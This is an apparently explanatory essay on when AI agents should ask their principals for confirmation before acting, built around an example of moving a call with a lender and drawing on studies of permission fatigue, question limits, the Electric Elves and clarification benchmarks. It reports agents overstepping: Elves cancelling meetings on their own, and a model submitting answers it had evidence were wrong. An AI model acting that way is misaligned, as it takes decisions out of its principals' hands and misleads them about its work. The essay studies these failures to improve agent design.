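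The 13.6% figure may not apply directly to other settings. Anthropic published it when it announced that auto mode would become the default, so the company was arguing for its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Those who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for example by approving requests more quickly from the start. On the other hand, a professional should find it easier to spot a dangerous command than to realize that "sync with R" involves a lender.

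Anthropic's data from ordinary use suggests the same thing. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Plans may need changes more often than single commands do, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone, but it shows that people who approve nearly every command don't approve everything. Plans are probably also easier to judge because they describe the work in terms of what the user wants to achieve.

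Many users turn off the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. An agent that asks too often can therefore lose the chance to ask. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

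### The Thursday call with an inattentive principal

Suppose, for illustration, that the principal notices a problem with the lender's call only 13.6% of the time when the agent asks about it. Nobody has measured how often people recognise their own lenders in a calendar question. Asking would then prevent an expected loss of 0.136 × 2,000p minutes, so p would have to be above about 1.1%, rather than 0.15%, for asking to be better than moving the call without asking.

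But an agent that thinks p is 1.1% shouldn't move the call anyway, because leaving it alone becomes the better choice once p passes 0.99%. The range in which asking is the best option has disappeared:

| Chance that the principal recognises a crucial call | Ask instead of moving it when p is above | Ask instead of leaving it when p is below | Is asking ever the best option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.17% | 7.7% | Yes |
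| 50% | 0.30% | 1.7% | Yes |
| 17% | 0.88% | 1.01% | Barely |
| 13.6% | 1.10% | 0.97% | No |
| 5% | 3.00% | 0.89% | No |

With these figures, asking is worthwhile only if the principal would recognise a crucial call at least 15% of the time. Below that rate, the agent should move the calls that are probably harmless and leave the others in place, unless naming the bank or the deadline would raise the rate to at least 15%.

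The same figures give a rough estimate of the time lost when a needless question uses up attention. If recognition falls steadily from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts, each prompt lowers it by 0.24 percentage points. If the agent will later ask about a call that really is crucial, each needless question before that one adds 0.0024 × 2,000 = 4.8 minutes to the expected loss, more than the 3 minutes it takes to answer. If there is only a one in ten chance that such a call is still to come, the extra loss is about half a minute.

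An inattentive principal can also mislead an agent that learns from past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust. If the principal quickly approves 50 calendar changes in a row, the agent learns little about whether they would mind the next one.

### A price for each question

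Counting an agent's questions treats them all as equally burdensome. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang and colleagues instead give each question a cost between 1 and 3:

cost = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10).

Here r is a score from 0 to 20 for how easy the question is to read and answer, and v is a score from 0 to 10 for how worthwhile it is to ask. A language model assigns both scores without seeing the user's reply. v is high only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task requires it and the user can supply it. A question with r = 16 and v = 8 has a cost of 1.4. The user-attention cost of a session is the sum of the costs of its questions.

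To test the formula, two annotators compared pairs of transcripts. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators judged the one with the higher attention cost to be more tiring 75% of the time, ignoring ties. The value score alone predicted their judgments almost as well, at 74%, while the number of words in the questions was little better than chance, at 57%. Pointless questions seem to be more tiring than long ones. But the annotators only read the conversations, so the test provides little evidence about lost concentration or how people respond after weeks of questions.

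### Limiting the number of questions

Zhang and colleagues then limited how many questions agents could ask. They tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, with simulated users on shopping and on customer service for a retailer, an airline and a telecoms company. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.8 optional questions per session.

| Limit on questions | Attention cost saved | Total reward kept | Benefit of asking kept |
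|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

Reward is the benchmark's score for completing the task. Agents that asked no questions earned about 35 points and agents with unlimited questions earned 49, so asking added about 14. Agents limited to one question lost half of that gain but kept most of the total reward, so the total makes limits on questions look better than they are.

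The savings also leave out confirmations that the company's policy required, more than three per session, though a user may not care whether a question was optional. When the researchers counted each required confirmation as one unit, the savings fell to 38%, 27% and 17%.

The right limit on questions depends on the agent. On the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and scored 5.5 points higher than it did without asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. When the researchers valued each unit of attention at three points of reward, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one.

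Two softer methods of control worked poorly. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention cost by only 16%, and a gate adapted from Dong and colleagues' value-of-information method did not reduce it at all. When three GPT models used the gate under the same limits as the other agents, the judge scored their questions 8.8 points lower on a 100-point scale, and the models received 4.6 fewer points of reward for the same attention cost.

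This is weak evidence against the value of information as a principle, because the gate measured information gain, not whether an answer would change the agent's action. Among the questions that passed the gate, its estimates did not correlate with the judge's value scores. Zhang and colleagues say their diagnosis applies to their adaptation, not to the original method.

### Checking each question against past answers

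A limit controls how many questions an agent asks, but not their quality. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a step they call memory-guided review. Before the agent asks a question, a second call to the same model compares it with a record of everything the user has said and a summary of what the agent has found. The model then approves the question, replaces it with a better one or blocks it.

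With the same limits, this review reduced attention use by a further 13%, and the reward fell by less than a point. It removed 20% of the questions that the judge had scored 4 or below, but only 5% of those scored 8 or above. Without the memory, the review removed good and bad questions at similar rates, and the reward was lower than for agents that used the same amount of attention.

On the shopping tasks, the review tended to treat the options on a product page as the user's preferences. It sometimes blocked a question about waist size because the page listed the available sizes, even though the list doesn't show which size the shopper wants. This weakness would be serious for the Thursday agent. A reviewer might see that R. is free on Monday and block the question about moving the call. When the researchers required a specific reason for each block, such as an earlier answer from the user,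 the average reward of three models on the shopping tasks rose from 40.0 to 45.2.

On the shopping tasks, failing to learn shoppers' requirements was a bigger problem than asking too many questions. Requests left out an average of 7.1 requirements, and agents with no limit learned only 31% of them. The value score doesn't measure these missed requirements because it applies only to questions that the agent asked.

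### The rare question that matters most

An average reward could easily hide the loss of a question like the one about the lender. Suppose a limit of three questions prevents the agent from asking about a crucial call in one session out of 500. The average reward would fall by at most 0.2 points out of 100, well within the experiment's margin of error. In the experiment, this limit saved about 0.94 questions per session. At 3 minutes per question, the principal would save 1,410 minutes over 500 sessions but lose the equivalent of 2,000 minutes with the loan.

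The value score has a similar limitation. It depends on whether the task requires the answer, but not on how much harm a wrong guess would do. A question about the colour of a shirt and one about a house loan could both score 10.

A limit on questions is most dangerous if the agent uses up its questions early. An agent that works through Thursday afternoon in order might ask about the first three doubtful entries and have no questions left for "sync with R." In the experiment, agents that kept asking after reaching the limit were told to use "reasonable defaults and your best judgment", which a calendar agent might take as permission to move the call. An agent with a limit should by default leave alone any entry it still has doubts about.

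Weighting each question more heavily than the last would handle the rare question better than a fixed limit. Suppose the agent counts the first question of the day as 3 minutes of the principal's time and each further question as a minute more than the one before. The fourth then counts as 6 minutes, so the agent would need a 0.3% chance of harm to ask it instead of moving the call. An agent that has seen the bank's address and puts the chance at 9% would still ask, provided it expects the principal to read the question properly. Only at the 17th question of the day, which counts as 19 minutes, would it stop asking about such a call and leave it on Thursday, which would still keep the loan safe.

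## Choosing the moment and the form

An agent that decides to ask a question must also decide when to ask, how long to wait for a reply, and what to do if none comes. Users of Horvitz's LookOut could answer quickly because they were sitting at the screen, and the calculations for the Thursday call have so far been based on the same assumption. But a principal may be in a meeting, driving or asleep. In 2000, much went wrong with a group of office agents that had no good plan for what to do when people didn't reply.

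### The Electric Elves

Researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute gave themselves personal agents called the Electric Elves. Each agent worked for one person and tracked their location through their calendar, computer activity and a GPS device. If its user seemed likely to miss a meeting, the agent could ask what to do, delay the meeting or cancel it. USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* describes a case involving Milind Tambe, the team's leader. Tambe had gone to the airport to collect a visitor, and GPS data showed that traffic would make him late for a meeting.

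In the first version, whenever a decision came up, the agent recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked its user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program turned the answers into two sets of if-then rules, one for choosing an action and one for deciding whether to ask first.

When the rules called for a question, the agent waited for an answer indefinitely. The other participants sat in the meeting room, and sometimes no answer came. The researchers then added a time limit, so that after five minutes of silence the agent acted alone. This helped, but once the agents were running around the clock they made serious mistakes, which Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Tambe describe in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*:

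| What an agent did | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled a meeting with the division director | It had drawn too broad a rule from its examples | Ask first, because a wrong cancellation is costly |
| Cancelled the group's weekly research meeting | The five minutes ran out, and it chose wrongly | Delay the meeting to give the user time to reply |
| Delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time | Its rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else | Make one longer delay |
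| Volunteered Tambe for an unwanted presentation | Its rule was too broad, and the time limit ran out | Allow more time for a reply |

When the user did not reply within five minutes, the time limit made the agent act alone on decisions it had learned to leave to the user, even though its judgement had not improved.

Five minutes was also far too short for many users. People took an average of five minutes to answer a question on their office computer, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to say whether they wanted to give a presentation. If the chance of a reply is the same in every minute, as the researchers assumed in their later calculations, about 63% of people at their desks would answer within five minutes, but only 8% of people using a handheld. The limit would mostly have expired for people who were away from their desks, and they were probably the ones most likely to be late.

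The agent that made almost 50 delays applied its rule correctly. Each five-minute delay was a small nuisance, but together they came to about four hours. Considering the delays one at a time hid the total, just as considering calendar entries one at a time can hide the combined risk of moving all twelve.

### Passing the decision back and forth

The researchers replaced the rules with plans that could pass a decision between the agent and its user several times. They call such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy. An agent might ask its user, delay the meeting if there is no answer, ask again, and only then decide for itself. To compare strategies, it estimates four things:

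1. The quality of each possible decision-maker's choice, Q(t), which is the expected utility of the decision that the person or the agent would make at time t.
2. The probability of a reply at each moment, P(t).
3. The waiting cost, W(t), which is the harm done by leaving the matter undecided until time t.
4. The cost of a delay, and how much waiting cost it saves.

A decision at time t is worth Q(t) − W(t). The agent doesn't know when the user will reply, so the value of asking and waiting is an average over the possible times:

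expected value = ∫ P(t) [Q(t) − W(t)] dt.

A delay does a fixed amount of harm but makes further waiting less harmful. If the agent postpones a meeting by 15 minutes, each further minute of waiting does only as much harm as it would have done 15 minutes earlier.

On the morning of the Thursday call, the agent in this example has seen the bank's address, so it puts the chance that the call is crucial at 9%. With the earlier figures, an answer from the principal is worth 15.2 minutes after subtracting the time it takes to give. Moving the call without an answer loses an expected 161.8 minutes, and leaving it alone is worth zero.

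R. wants to know by noon whether the call is going ahead. The principal is in a workshop and has a 50% chance of replying by noon. If they don't, they have a 50% chance of replying between noon and two. Each hour R. is kept waiting after noon counts as 30 minutes of harm, but asking R. for two more hours counts as only 2 minutes.

| Strategy | Calculation | Expected value in minutes |
|---|---|---|
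| Ask, then move the call at noon if there is no reply | 0.5 × 15.2 − 0.5 × 161.8 | −73.3 |
| Ask, and keep R. waiting until two if there is no reply | 0.5 × 15.2 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 15.2 − 60) | −18.6 |
| Ask, then leave the call alone if there is no reply by noon | 0.5 × 15.2 | 7.6 |
| Ask, get two more hours from R., ask again, then leave the call alone | 0.5 × 15.2 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 15.2 − 2) | 10.4 |

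Acting on silence is the worst strategy here, and waiting without telling R. is the next worst. These were the Elves' two early designs. "Ask, then act" is reasonable if the agent's action is the cautious one, and it improves with a second question and a delay that does little harm.

The delay is worthwhile only if it has a fair chance of producing an answer. If the principal had just a 10% chance of replying in each period, the delay would make the result 0.4 minutes worse. At 50%, it improves the result by 2.8 minutes, but at 95% by only 0.6, because the agent will probably have its answer before noon anyway. Scerri and colleagues also found in their model that a delay was most useful when a reply was neither very likely nor very unlikely.

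Repeated delays soon stop being worthwhile if each does more harm than the last. Suppose each new request annoys R. twice as much as the one before, so that the three requests are as bad as losing 2, 4 and 8 minutes. Waiting two more hours gives a 50% chance of an answer worth 15.2 minutes, an average gain of 7.6 minutes, so the agent should ask R. for more time at most twice. The repaired Elves also gave each postponement of a meeting a larger penalty than the one before, and could never make a fourth.

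If an agent has asked the user and had no reply, it makes sense for it to decide for itself when the harm from waiting accelerates, as it does when a room full of people is waiting for someone who hasn't arrived. If the harm grows at a steady rate and the chance of a reply stays the same, waiting is as worthwhile after an hour as it was at the start, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting.

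### The repaired agents in daily use

Each repaired agent calculated its plan in advance, using a model of how the time, its user's location and any reply might change. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes one of these plans. Five minutes before a meeting, the agent asks an absent user what to do. If the user still hasn't arrived when the meeting is due to start, the agent waits, and five minutes later it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes.

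No single plan suited every meeting. These are the expected values that Scerri and colleagues calculated for some simple strategies:

| Situation | Decide alone | Ask, then decide | Ask, delay, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

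The user was an active participant in the small meetings and a passive one in the large meeting. Asking the user was very valuable when the user was nearby and the meeting was small. When the user was unlikely to answer soon and many people were waiting, asking gained nothing and a delay made matters worse. Asking and waiting indefinitely had a large negative value in every situation the researchers considered.

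Ten people used the Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of those changes on their own. They never repeated their earlier serious mistakes, and most of their remaining errors were asking users questions a few minutes too early.

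The agents had some drawbacks. Some people began arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Others disliked having their location on a web page. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a retrospective on the project, draws lessons about privacy and social norms in offices as well as about when agents should act alone.

The deployment is encouraging, but the users belonged to the research group that built the agents, and nobody tested another method alongside them. It also provides little evidence about rare harm. If one meeting in 500 is crucial, 700 meetings would include only one or two.

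The repair also depended on the designers knowing what was at stake. They gave the agents penalties based on the size of a meeting and the user's role in it, so wrongly cancelling a director's meeting carried a high penalty. A half-hour call with one person would have counted as a small meeting that was easy to move. Such an agent would handle the principal's silence well, but it might never ask about the lender's call.

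### How quickly an answer loses its value

The Elves had a clear deadline, the start of the meeting. In a longer task, the best moment to ask depends on how much of the work relies on the answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this by controlling when agents received missing information.

The researchers took 84 tasks from the LHAW benchmark, each with something missing from the instructions. The missing information was the goal (what to produce), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule or limit) or context. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the researchers inserted the information partway through as a casual message, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." It arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions that the same model usually took with full instructions. For comparison, the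 agents also tried each task with full instructions and with the information missing throughout.

Three or four models, all now superseded, attempted each version three times. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded:

| Task and missing information | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool tasks: goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
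| Short tool tasks: input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Short tool tasks: constraint | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| Short tool tasks: context | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Code repair: goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Code repair: input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Code repair: constraint | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |
| Code repair: context | 67 | 92 | 92 | 67 | 92 | 92 | 75 |

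On the short tool tasks, information about the goal helped almost as much 10% of the way through as at the start, but was much less useful by 30%. Missing inputs mattered less, partly because agents could find some of them by exploring. We can't learn anything about timing from the constraint results on these tasks, because agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions. On code repair, information about constraints became less useful slowly and still helped at 90%. The context results there come from very few cases and are too erratic to interpret. In a third set of tasks, set in a simulated company, timing made little visible difference because agents succeeded in at most 29% of cases even with full instructions.

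An answer late in a task can still help an agent. In Gulati and colleagues' code repair results, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through succeeded in 71% of cases, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. These figures don't support the paper's general conclusion that an answer in the second half of a task leaves the agent worse off than no answer.

The researchers explain the decline by how far the agent has committed itself. Let C(t) be the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depended on the missing information. Then

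value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)).

In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet but didn't specify the format. Agents that learned the format 10% of the way through the task used it from the beginning. When they learned it at 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had finished in the wrong format. Some agents also introduced rounding errors into a budget report when they learned halfway through that figures should be in thousands and converted them.

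This suggests asking different questions about Thursday afternoon at different times. If the agent doesn't know whether the principal wants the time for quiet work or for a train journey, it should ask at the start, because the answer affects every entry. A phone call, for example, might be fine on a train but not during quiet work. The importance of R.'s call affects only one action, so the agent can deal with the other eleven entries before asking about it. It may find the lender's email in the meantime and no longer need to ask. If it does still need to ask, it should do so before moving the call, because R. may then give Thursday's slot to someone else, and the answer could immediately become much less useful.

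The experiment probably overstates how much asking a question would help in practice, because the agents received accurate information without having to notice that anything was missing, and nobody had to stop work to provide it. It may also understate the harm of a late answer, because the agents could usually redo a step in the test environments, whereas some real mistakes, such as missing a loan deadline, can't be undone.

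### From a question to a notice

The agent can put the same doubt to the principal in several forms, which differ mainly in what happens if the principal doesn't respond:

| Form | If the principal doesn't respond | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate question | The call stays on Thursday | It may come at a bad moment |
| Batched questions | Every doubtful entry stays | The batch may be too late for one of them |
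| Draft for approval | The whole afternoon stays as it is | The crucial line can hide among ordinary ones |
| Delayed execution with a chance to cancel | The agent moves the call at a stated time | Silence counts as consent |
| Notice afterwards | The call stays on Monday | The principal has to spot the mistake and undo it |

Batching questions saves time because the principal has to return to their work only once. Suppose each question takes the principal 3 minutes, 1 to answer it and 2 to return to work. Four separate questions then take 12 minutes, and a batch of four takes 6. The agent can hold its questions until the principal finishes a meeting, for example, but it should send the batch early enough for the most urgent question to be answered in time.

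A draft lets the principal judge the afternoon as a whole. People seem to read plans more critically than single requests, since Claude Code's users reject far more of its plans than of its commands. But if the lender's call is the seventh of twelve lines, the principal may approve the draft without noticing it. The agent should put the doubtful entries at the top, with its reasons, and list the routine ones underneath.

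Delayed execution holds back a change until a person or program has had a chance to check it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for whole tasks. The agent makes its local changes in a temporary copy, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. At the end of the task, the system checks everything together, then either saves the changes and releases the messages or discards them all. In the main example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, and prepares to post the summary in a staff chat. Each step looks reasonable alone, but the final check can trace the message back to the secret key.

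On 45 tasks in which an agent would otherwise break a rule, the system stopped every violation before it took effect, while methods modelled on existing safeguards stopped 14. The check would detect a threat to the principal's house only if a rule covered it. Even without such a rule, the outbox would still be useful on Thursday, because if the agent found the lender's email while dealing with the ninth entry, it could withdraw a change to the third before R. received anything.

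The agent can also tell the principal about the pending change, for instance with "I'll move the call with R. at five o'clock unless you object." This is gentler than a question because it needs no reply, but it repeats the Elves' mistake of acting on silence. The agent should use it only if it would be willing to move the call without hearing from the principal. Otherwise, it should say that it will not move the call unless the principal agrees.

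### What undo changes

A notice afterwards depends on the principal being able to reverse the action. The earlier estimate assumed that the principal would reverse a crucial move in time 90% of the time and take 10 minutes to put the call back. With a one-tap undo, those 10 minutes almost disappear, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 2,000 = 200 minutes and the threshold for asking rises slightly, to 3/200, or 1.5%. The chance that the principal acts in time matters much more:

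| Chance that the principal reverses a crucial move in time | Expected loss from moving a crucial call | Ask when the chance that it is crucial is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 minutes | 0.15% |
| 50% | 1,000 minutes | 0.3% |
| 90% | 200 minutes | 1.5% |
| 99% | 20 minutes | 15% |

An agent that has seen the bank's address and estimates the chance at 9% should therefore still ask, unless undoing the action is almost certain to work.

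These figures are based on a principal who always recognises the problem when asked. A principal who has stopped reading prompts closely will miss it in a question and in a notice. Suppose they recognise a crucial call only half the time in either form, and reverse 90% of the mistakes they recognise. The expected loss for a crucial call is then 1,000 minutes if the agent asks and 1,100 if it moves the call and sends a notice. Asking is better than sending a notice only when the chance of harm is above 3%, but leaving the call alone is better than asking when that chance is above about 1.7%, so asking is never the best choice. The agent should move the call and send a notice if the chance of harm is below about 1.8%, and otherwise leave the call where it is.

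Whether an action is reversible can also change with time. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes:

- actions that change nothing, such as reading a file
- reversible actions, which the agent can undo exactly, such as creating a file
- compensable actions, where the agent can only make amends, such as sending a correction to an email or cancelling a ticket for a fee
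- irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of something

Moving the lender's call could pass through the last three. The agent can reverse the move until R. sees it. Once R. has booked something else for Thursday, the agent can only apologise and look for another time before Friday's deadline. After the deadline, the agent can't repair the damage. A notice that reaches the principal within minutes is therefore much more useful than a daily summary, even if the principal reads both carefully.

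Zhai and colleagues also tested how an agent should respond when its user corrects it partway through a task. In their method, the agent returns to just before the first costly action that conflicts with the correction, undoes or compensates for what followed, and continues from there. In experiments with DeepSeek-V3, this worked about as well as starting over and wasted about one-fifteenth as many completed steps. The approach makes sense when later steps build on earlier ones. But calendar entries are mostly independent, so if the principal objects to moving R.'s call, the agent can move it back and leave the other changes in place.

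The agent has to prepare to undo an action before taking it. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for managing several agents at once, requires each tool to save whatever it would need to reverse an action before carrying it out. For example, a tool that deletes a database must first copy its contents, because they can't be reconstructed afterwards. *CoAgent* treats payments and emails to outsiders as impossible to reverse. For the Thursday call, the agent should record the original time, guests and joining details, and perhaps keep the slot free on the principal's calendar for a few hours, though it can't reserve R.'s time.

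Few systems can roll back a mistake. *Always-On Agents* surveyed 435 works and found a way to do so in only 27. That count includes systems that can only correct their own stored facts, so ways to undo effects on the outside world are even rarer.

### What to put in the message

In every form, the message has to help the principal connect a half-hour calendar entry with a house. An agent that had found the email could include the following:

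| Part of the message | Example |
|---|---|
| Who is affected | "R. at the bank" |
| What the change puts at risk | "Monday is after Friday's deadline for your loan." |
| Where the agent learned this | "R.'s email from last month mentions the deadline." |
| What happens without a reply | "I'll leave the call on Thursday unless you tell me to move it." |
| Whether the principal can undo the change | "If I move it, R. may not be free on Thursday again." |

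*POLAR* (2026) provides something like the last of these. Before a person approves an action, it works out the steps that would reverse it and lets the person inspect them. A principal who can see that recovery depends on R. still being free has a better reason to stop and think than one who sees only an "undo" button.

Naming the bank could make the question worth asking by helping the principal recognise a crucial call. At a 9% chance of harm, asking is 39 minutes worse than leaving the call alone if the principal recognises such a call 70% of the time, but 13 minutes better if they recognise it 99% of the time.

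An agent that has seen only the bank's address can't mention a loan or a deadline. It should say what it knows and what it doesn't: "R.'s address is at a bank, and I can't tell what the call is for. Would anything go wrong if it happened on Monday instead of Thursday?" To answer, the principal has to think about consequences, which is easy to skip when the agent only asks for permission.

Routine changes need much less explanation. The agent can cover the other eleven entries in one line, with a link to the details, so that the principal can focus on the lender's call.

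## How current agents ask, and how training changes it

A well-worded question can save the loan only if the agent asks it. Researchers usually test whether an agent will ask by hiding something it needs and giving it someone to ask. These tests can measure whether the agent asks when it should, stays silent when it can, and uses the answer. An agent may do well on one measure and badly on the others. For example, an agent that asks about everything never misses a necessary question, but it also asks when it could have stayed silent.

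### Three tests of asking

*LHAW* contains 285 variants of office, coding and tool-use tasks. A language model split each task's instructions into separate details, such as a file's location or the required format, and deleted one or two of them. The researchers then ran agents on the variants and called a deletion critical if every attempt failed, and benign if agents reliably worked out the missing detail themselves. Agents could ask a simulated user, which answered questions about the deleted details and otherwise told the agents to use their best judgement.

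In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) made the gaps harder to notice. Annotators rewrote 300 code-repair and database tasks so that each contained three to five "blockers", which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory facts. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". When the agent asked a question, a language model compared it with a list of blockers and returned either the exact fact or the words "irrelevant question". Most blockers become apparent only after the agent has started work. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

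*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) introduced ClarifyBench, a benchmark that covers document editing, vehicle control, share trading, travel and file management. It mixes 241 complete requests with 213 ambiguous ones and 198 that would cause an error if the agent carried them out as worded. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and then makes follow-up requests.

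### Asking when it should

These are some of the results from *LHAW*. Success means that at least one of three attempts passed.

| Model | Tool tasks: runs with a question | Tool tasks: success without and with asking | Code repair: runs with a question | Code repair: success without and with asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
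| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

Newer models have replaced all three, but the differences between tasks are still informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in most of the tool tasks and hardly ever while repairing code. Trinh and colleagues also found that models noticed fewer gaps in code than in databases. They suggest that models know so much about ordinary engineering practice that they make a confident best guess. Calendars are familiar too, so an agent might guess similarly about a half-hour call.

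The way a detail was left out also mattered. In *LHAW*, agents often made a confident but wrong assumption when a vague phrase such as "the file" replaced the detail. Deleting the detail may have made the gap easier to notice. "Sync with R." is vague in the same way as "the file", because it looks like a complete description of a meeting.

On the database tasks in HiL-Bench, models did well with all the facts and badly when they had to ask for them:

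| Model | Completed with all the facts | Completed when it had to ask | Blockers it asked about | Questions that hit a blocker | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 4.5 |

On code repair, none of these three models completed more than 10% of tasks when it had to ask. Completion rates understate how well the models ask, because missing a single blocker is enough to fail a task. If an agent has an independent 50% chance of finding each of four blockers, it finds all four in only one attempt in 16. The share of blockers an agent asks about better measures whether it asks when it should.

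Trinh and colleagues combine that share, called recall, with precision, the share of questions that hit a blocker. Their score is

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The score is low if either recall or precision is low. An agent that found four of five blockers by asking 50 questions would have 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it would score 14.5%.

The best model in the paper, GPT-5.5, had an Ask-F1 of 53% and completed 29% of tasks. The newest models are evidently much better at this kind of task, though still well short of a perfect score. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7, MuseSpark 1.3 scores 66.9 and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3, all higher than GPT-5.5's score on either measure.

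### Staying silent when it can

HiL-Bench penalises irrelevant questions, but every task in it lacks some information the agent needs. An agent that always asked at least one question would therefore never be wrong to ask, and the benchmark can't measure how often it would bother users who had given complete instructions.

Over a third of the requests in ClarifyBench are complete, so it can show whether agents ask more questions when a request is ambiguous. An ordinary GPT-4o agent with the option to ask asked the user an average of 2.68 questions when the request was ambiguous and 2.15 when it was complete. These counts cover whole conversations, including follow-up requests, but the agent clearly had trouble telling the two kinds of request apart.

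Suri and colleagues' own method, SAGE-Agent, asks only if the answer would settle enough of the details that a tool requires. With GPT-4o, it got 59.7% of tool calls completely right on ambiguous requests, compared with 42.9% for the ordinary agent and 55.7% for the best alternative. It also asked about half as many questions as the ordinary agent:

| Agent | Questions on ambiguous requests | Questions on complete requests |
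|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, GPT-4o | 2.68 | 2.15 |
| SAGE-Agent, GPT-4o | 1.39 | 1.08 |
| Ordinary agent, Qwen2.5-14B | 1.78 | 1.69 |
| SAGE-Agent, Qwen2.5-14B | 1.41 | 0.93 |

With GPT-4o, the method cut questions by about half on both complete and ambiguous requests, so the model asked less without getting better at judging when to ask. With Qwen2.5-14B, it cut questions by 45% on complete requests and only 21% on ambiguous ones, which is closer to what a user would want. Both models are old, so these figures don't show how often current agents ask needlessly.

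Instructions can also change how much an agent asks. The *LHAW* researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of its user and counted its questions over 300 runs:

| What the instructions said about the user | Questions | Points gained by asking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Waiting in a live session to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 |
| Very busy, and not to be disturbed unless guessing would cause a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |

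The points measure the rise in the agent's average score for partial progress. Describing the user as waiting led to 80 more questions but only 2.3 more points, so most of the extra questions must have been of little use. Describing the user as busy led to 62 fewer questions and 6.6 fewer points, so some of the dropped questions had been worth asking. The description was the agent's only information about how much an interruption would disturb the user, and the agent couldn't drop only the useless questions.

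### Using the answer

An agent can ask the right question and still fail. On *LHAW*'s tool tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 47% of the time when it couldn't ask questions, 78% when it could, and 100% when it had full instructions. Misused answers don't explain all of the remaining gap, because the agent asked nothing in 27% of the runs where it could ask.

The researchers had a language model label other faults in runs that included a question. It found that agents had trouble using the answer in 7% to 15% of these runs, depending on the agent, and misread the reply in 8% to 30%. Badly constructed questions were far more common, at 45% to 97%, mostly because agents packed several questions into one. A principal who gets three questions in one message may well answer only the first.

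Agents may also notice a problem and do nothing. Trinh and colleagues examined 20 failures in which Claude Opus 4.6 had pursued the wrong objective or made something up, even though it could ask for help. In eight of them, the agent had clear evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway. Yet it was the only model tested that would state outright that a task was impossible, so recognising a gap and acting on it seem to be separate skills. An agent that writes "this may be a lender" in its notes and then moves the call would make the same mistake.

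### How often Claude Code asks in ordinary use

Benchmark designers choose the tasks and what the instructions leave out. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) instead analysed about 500,000 of people's sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the difference grew as tasks became more complex. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest.

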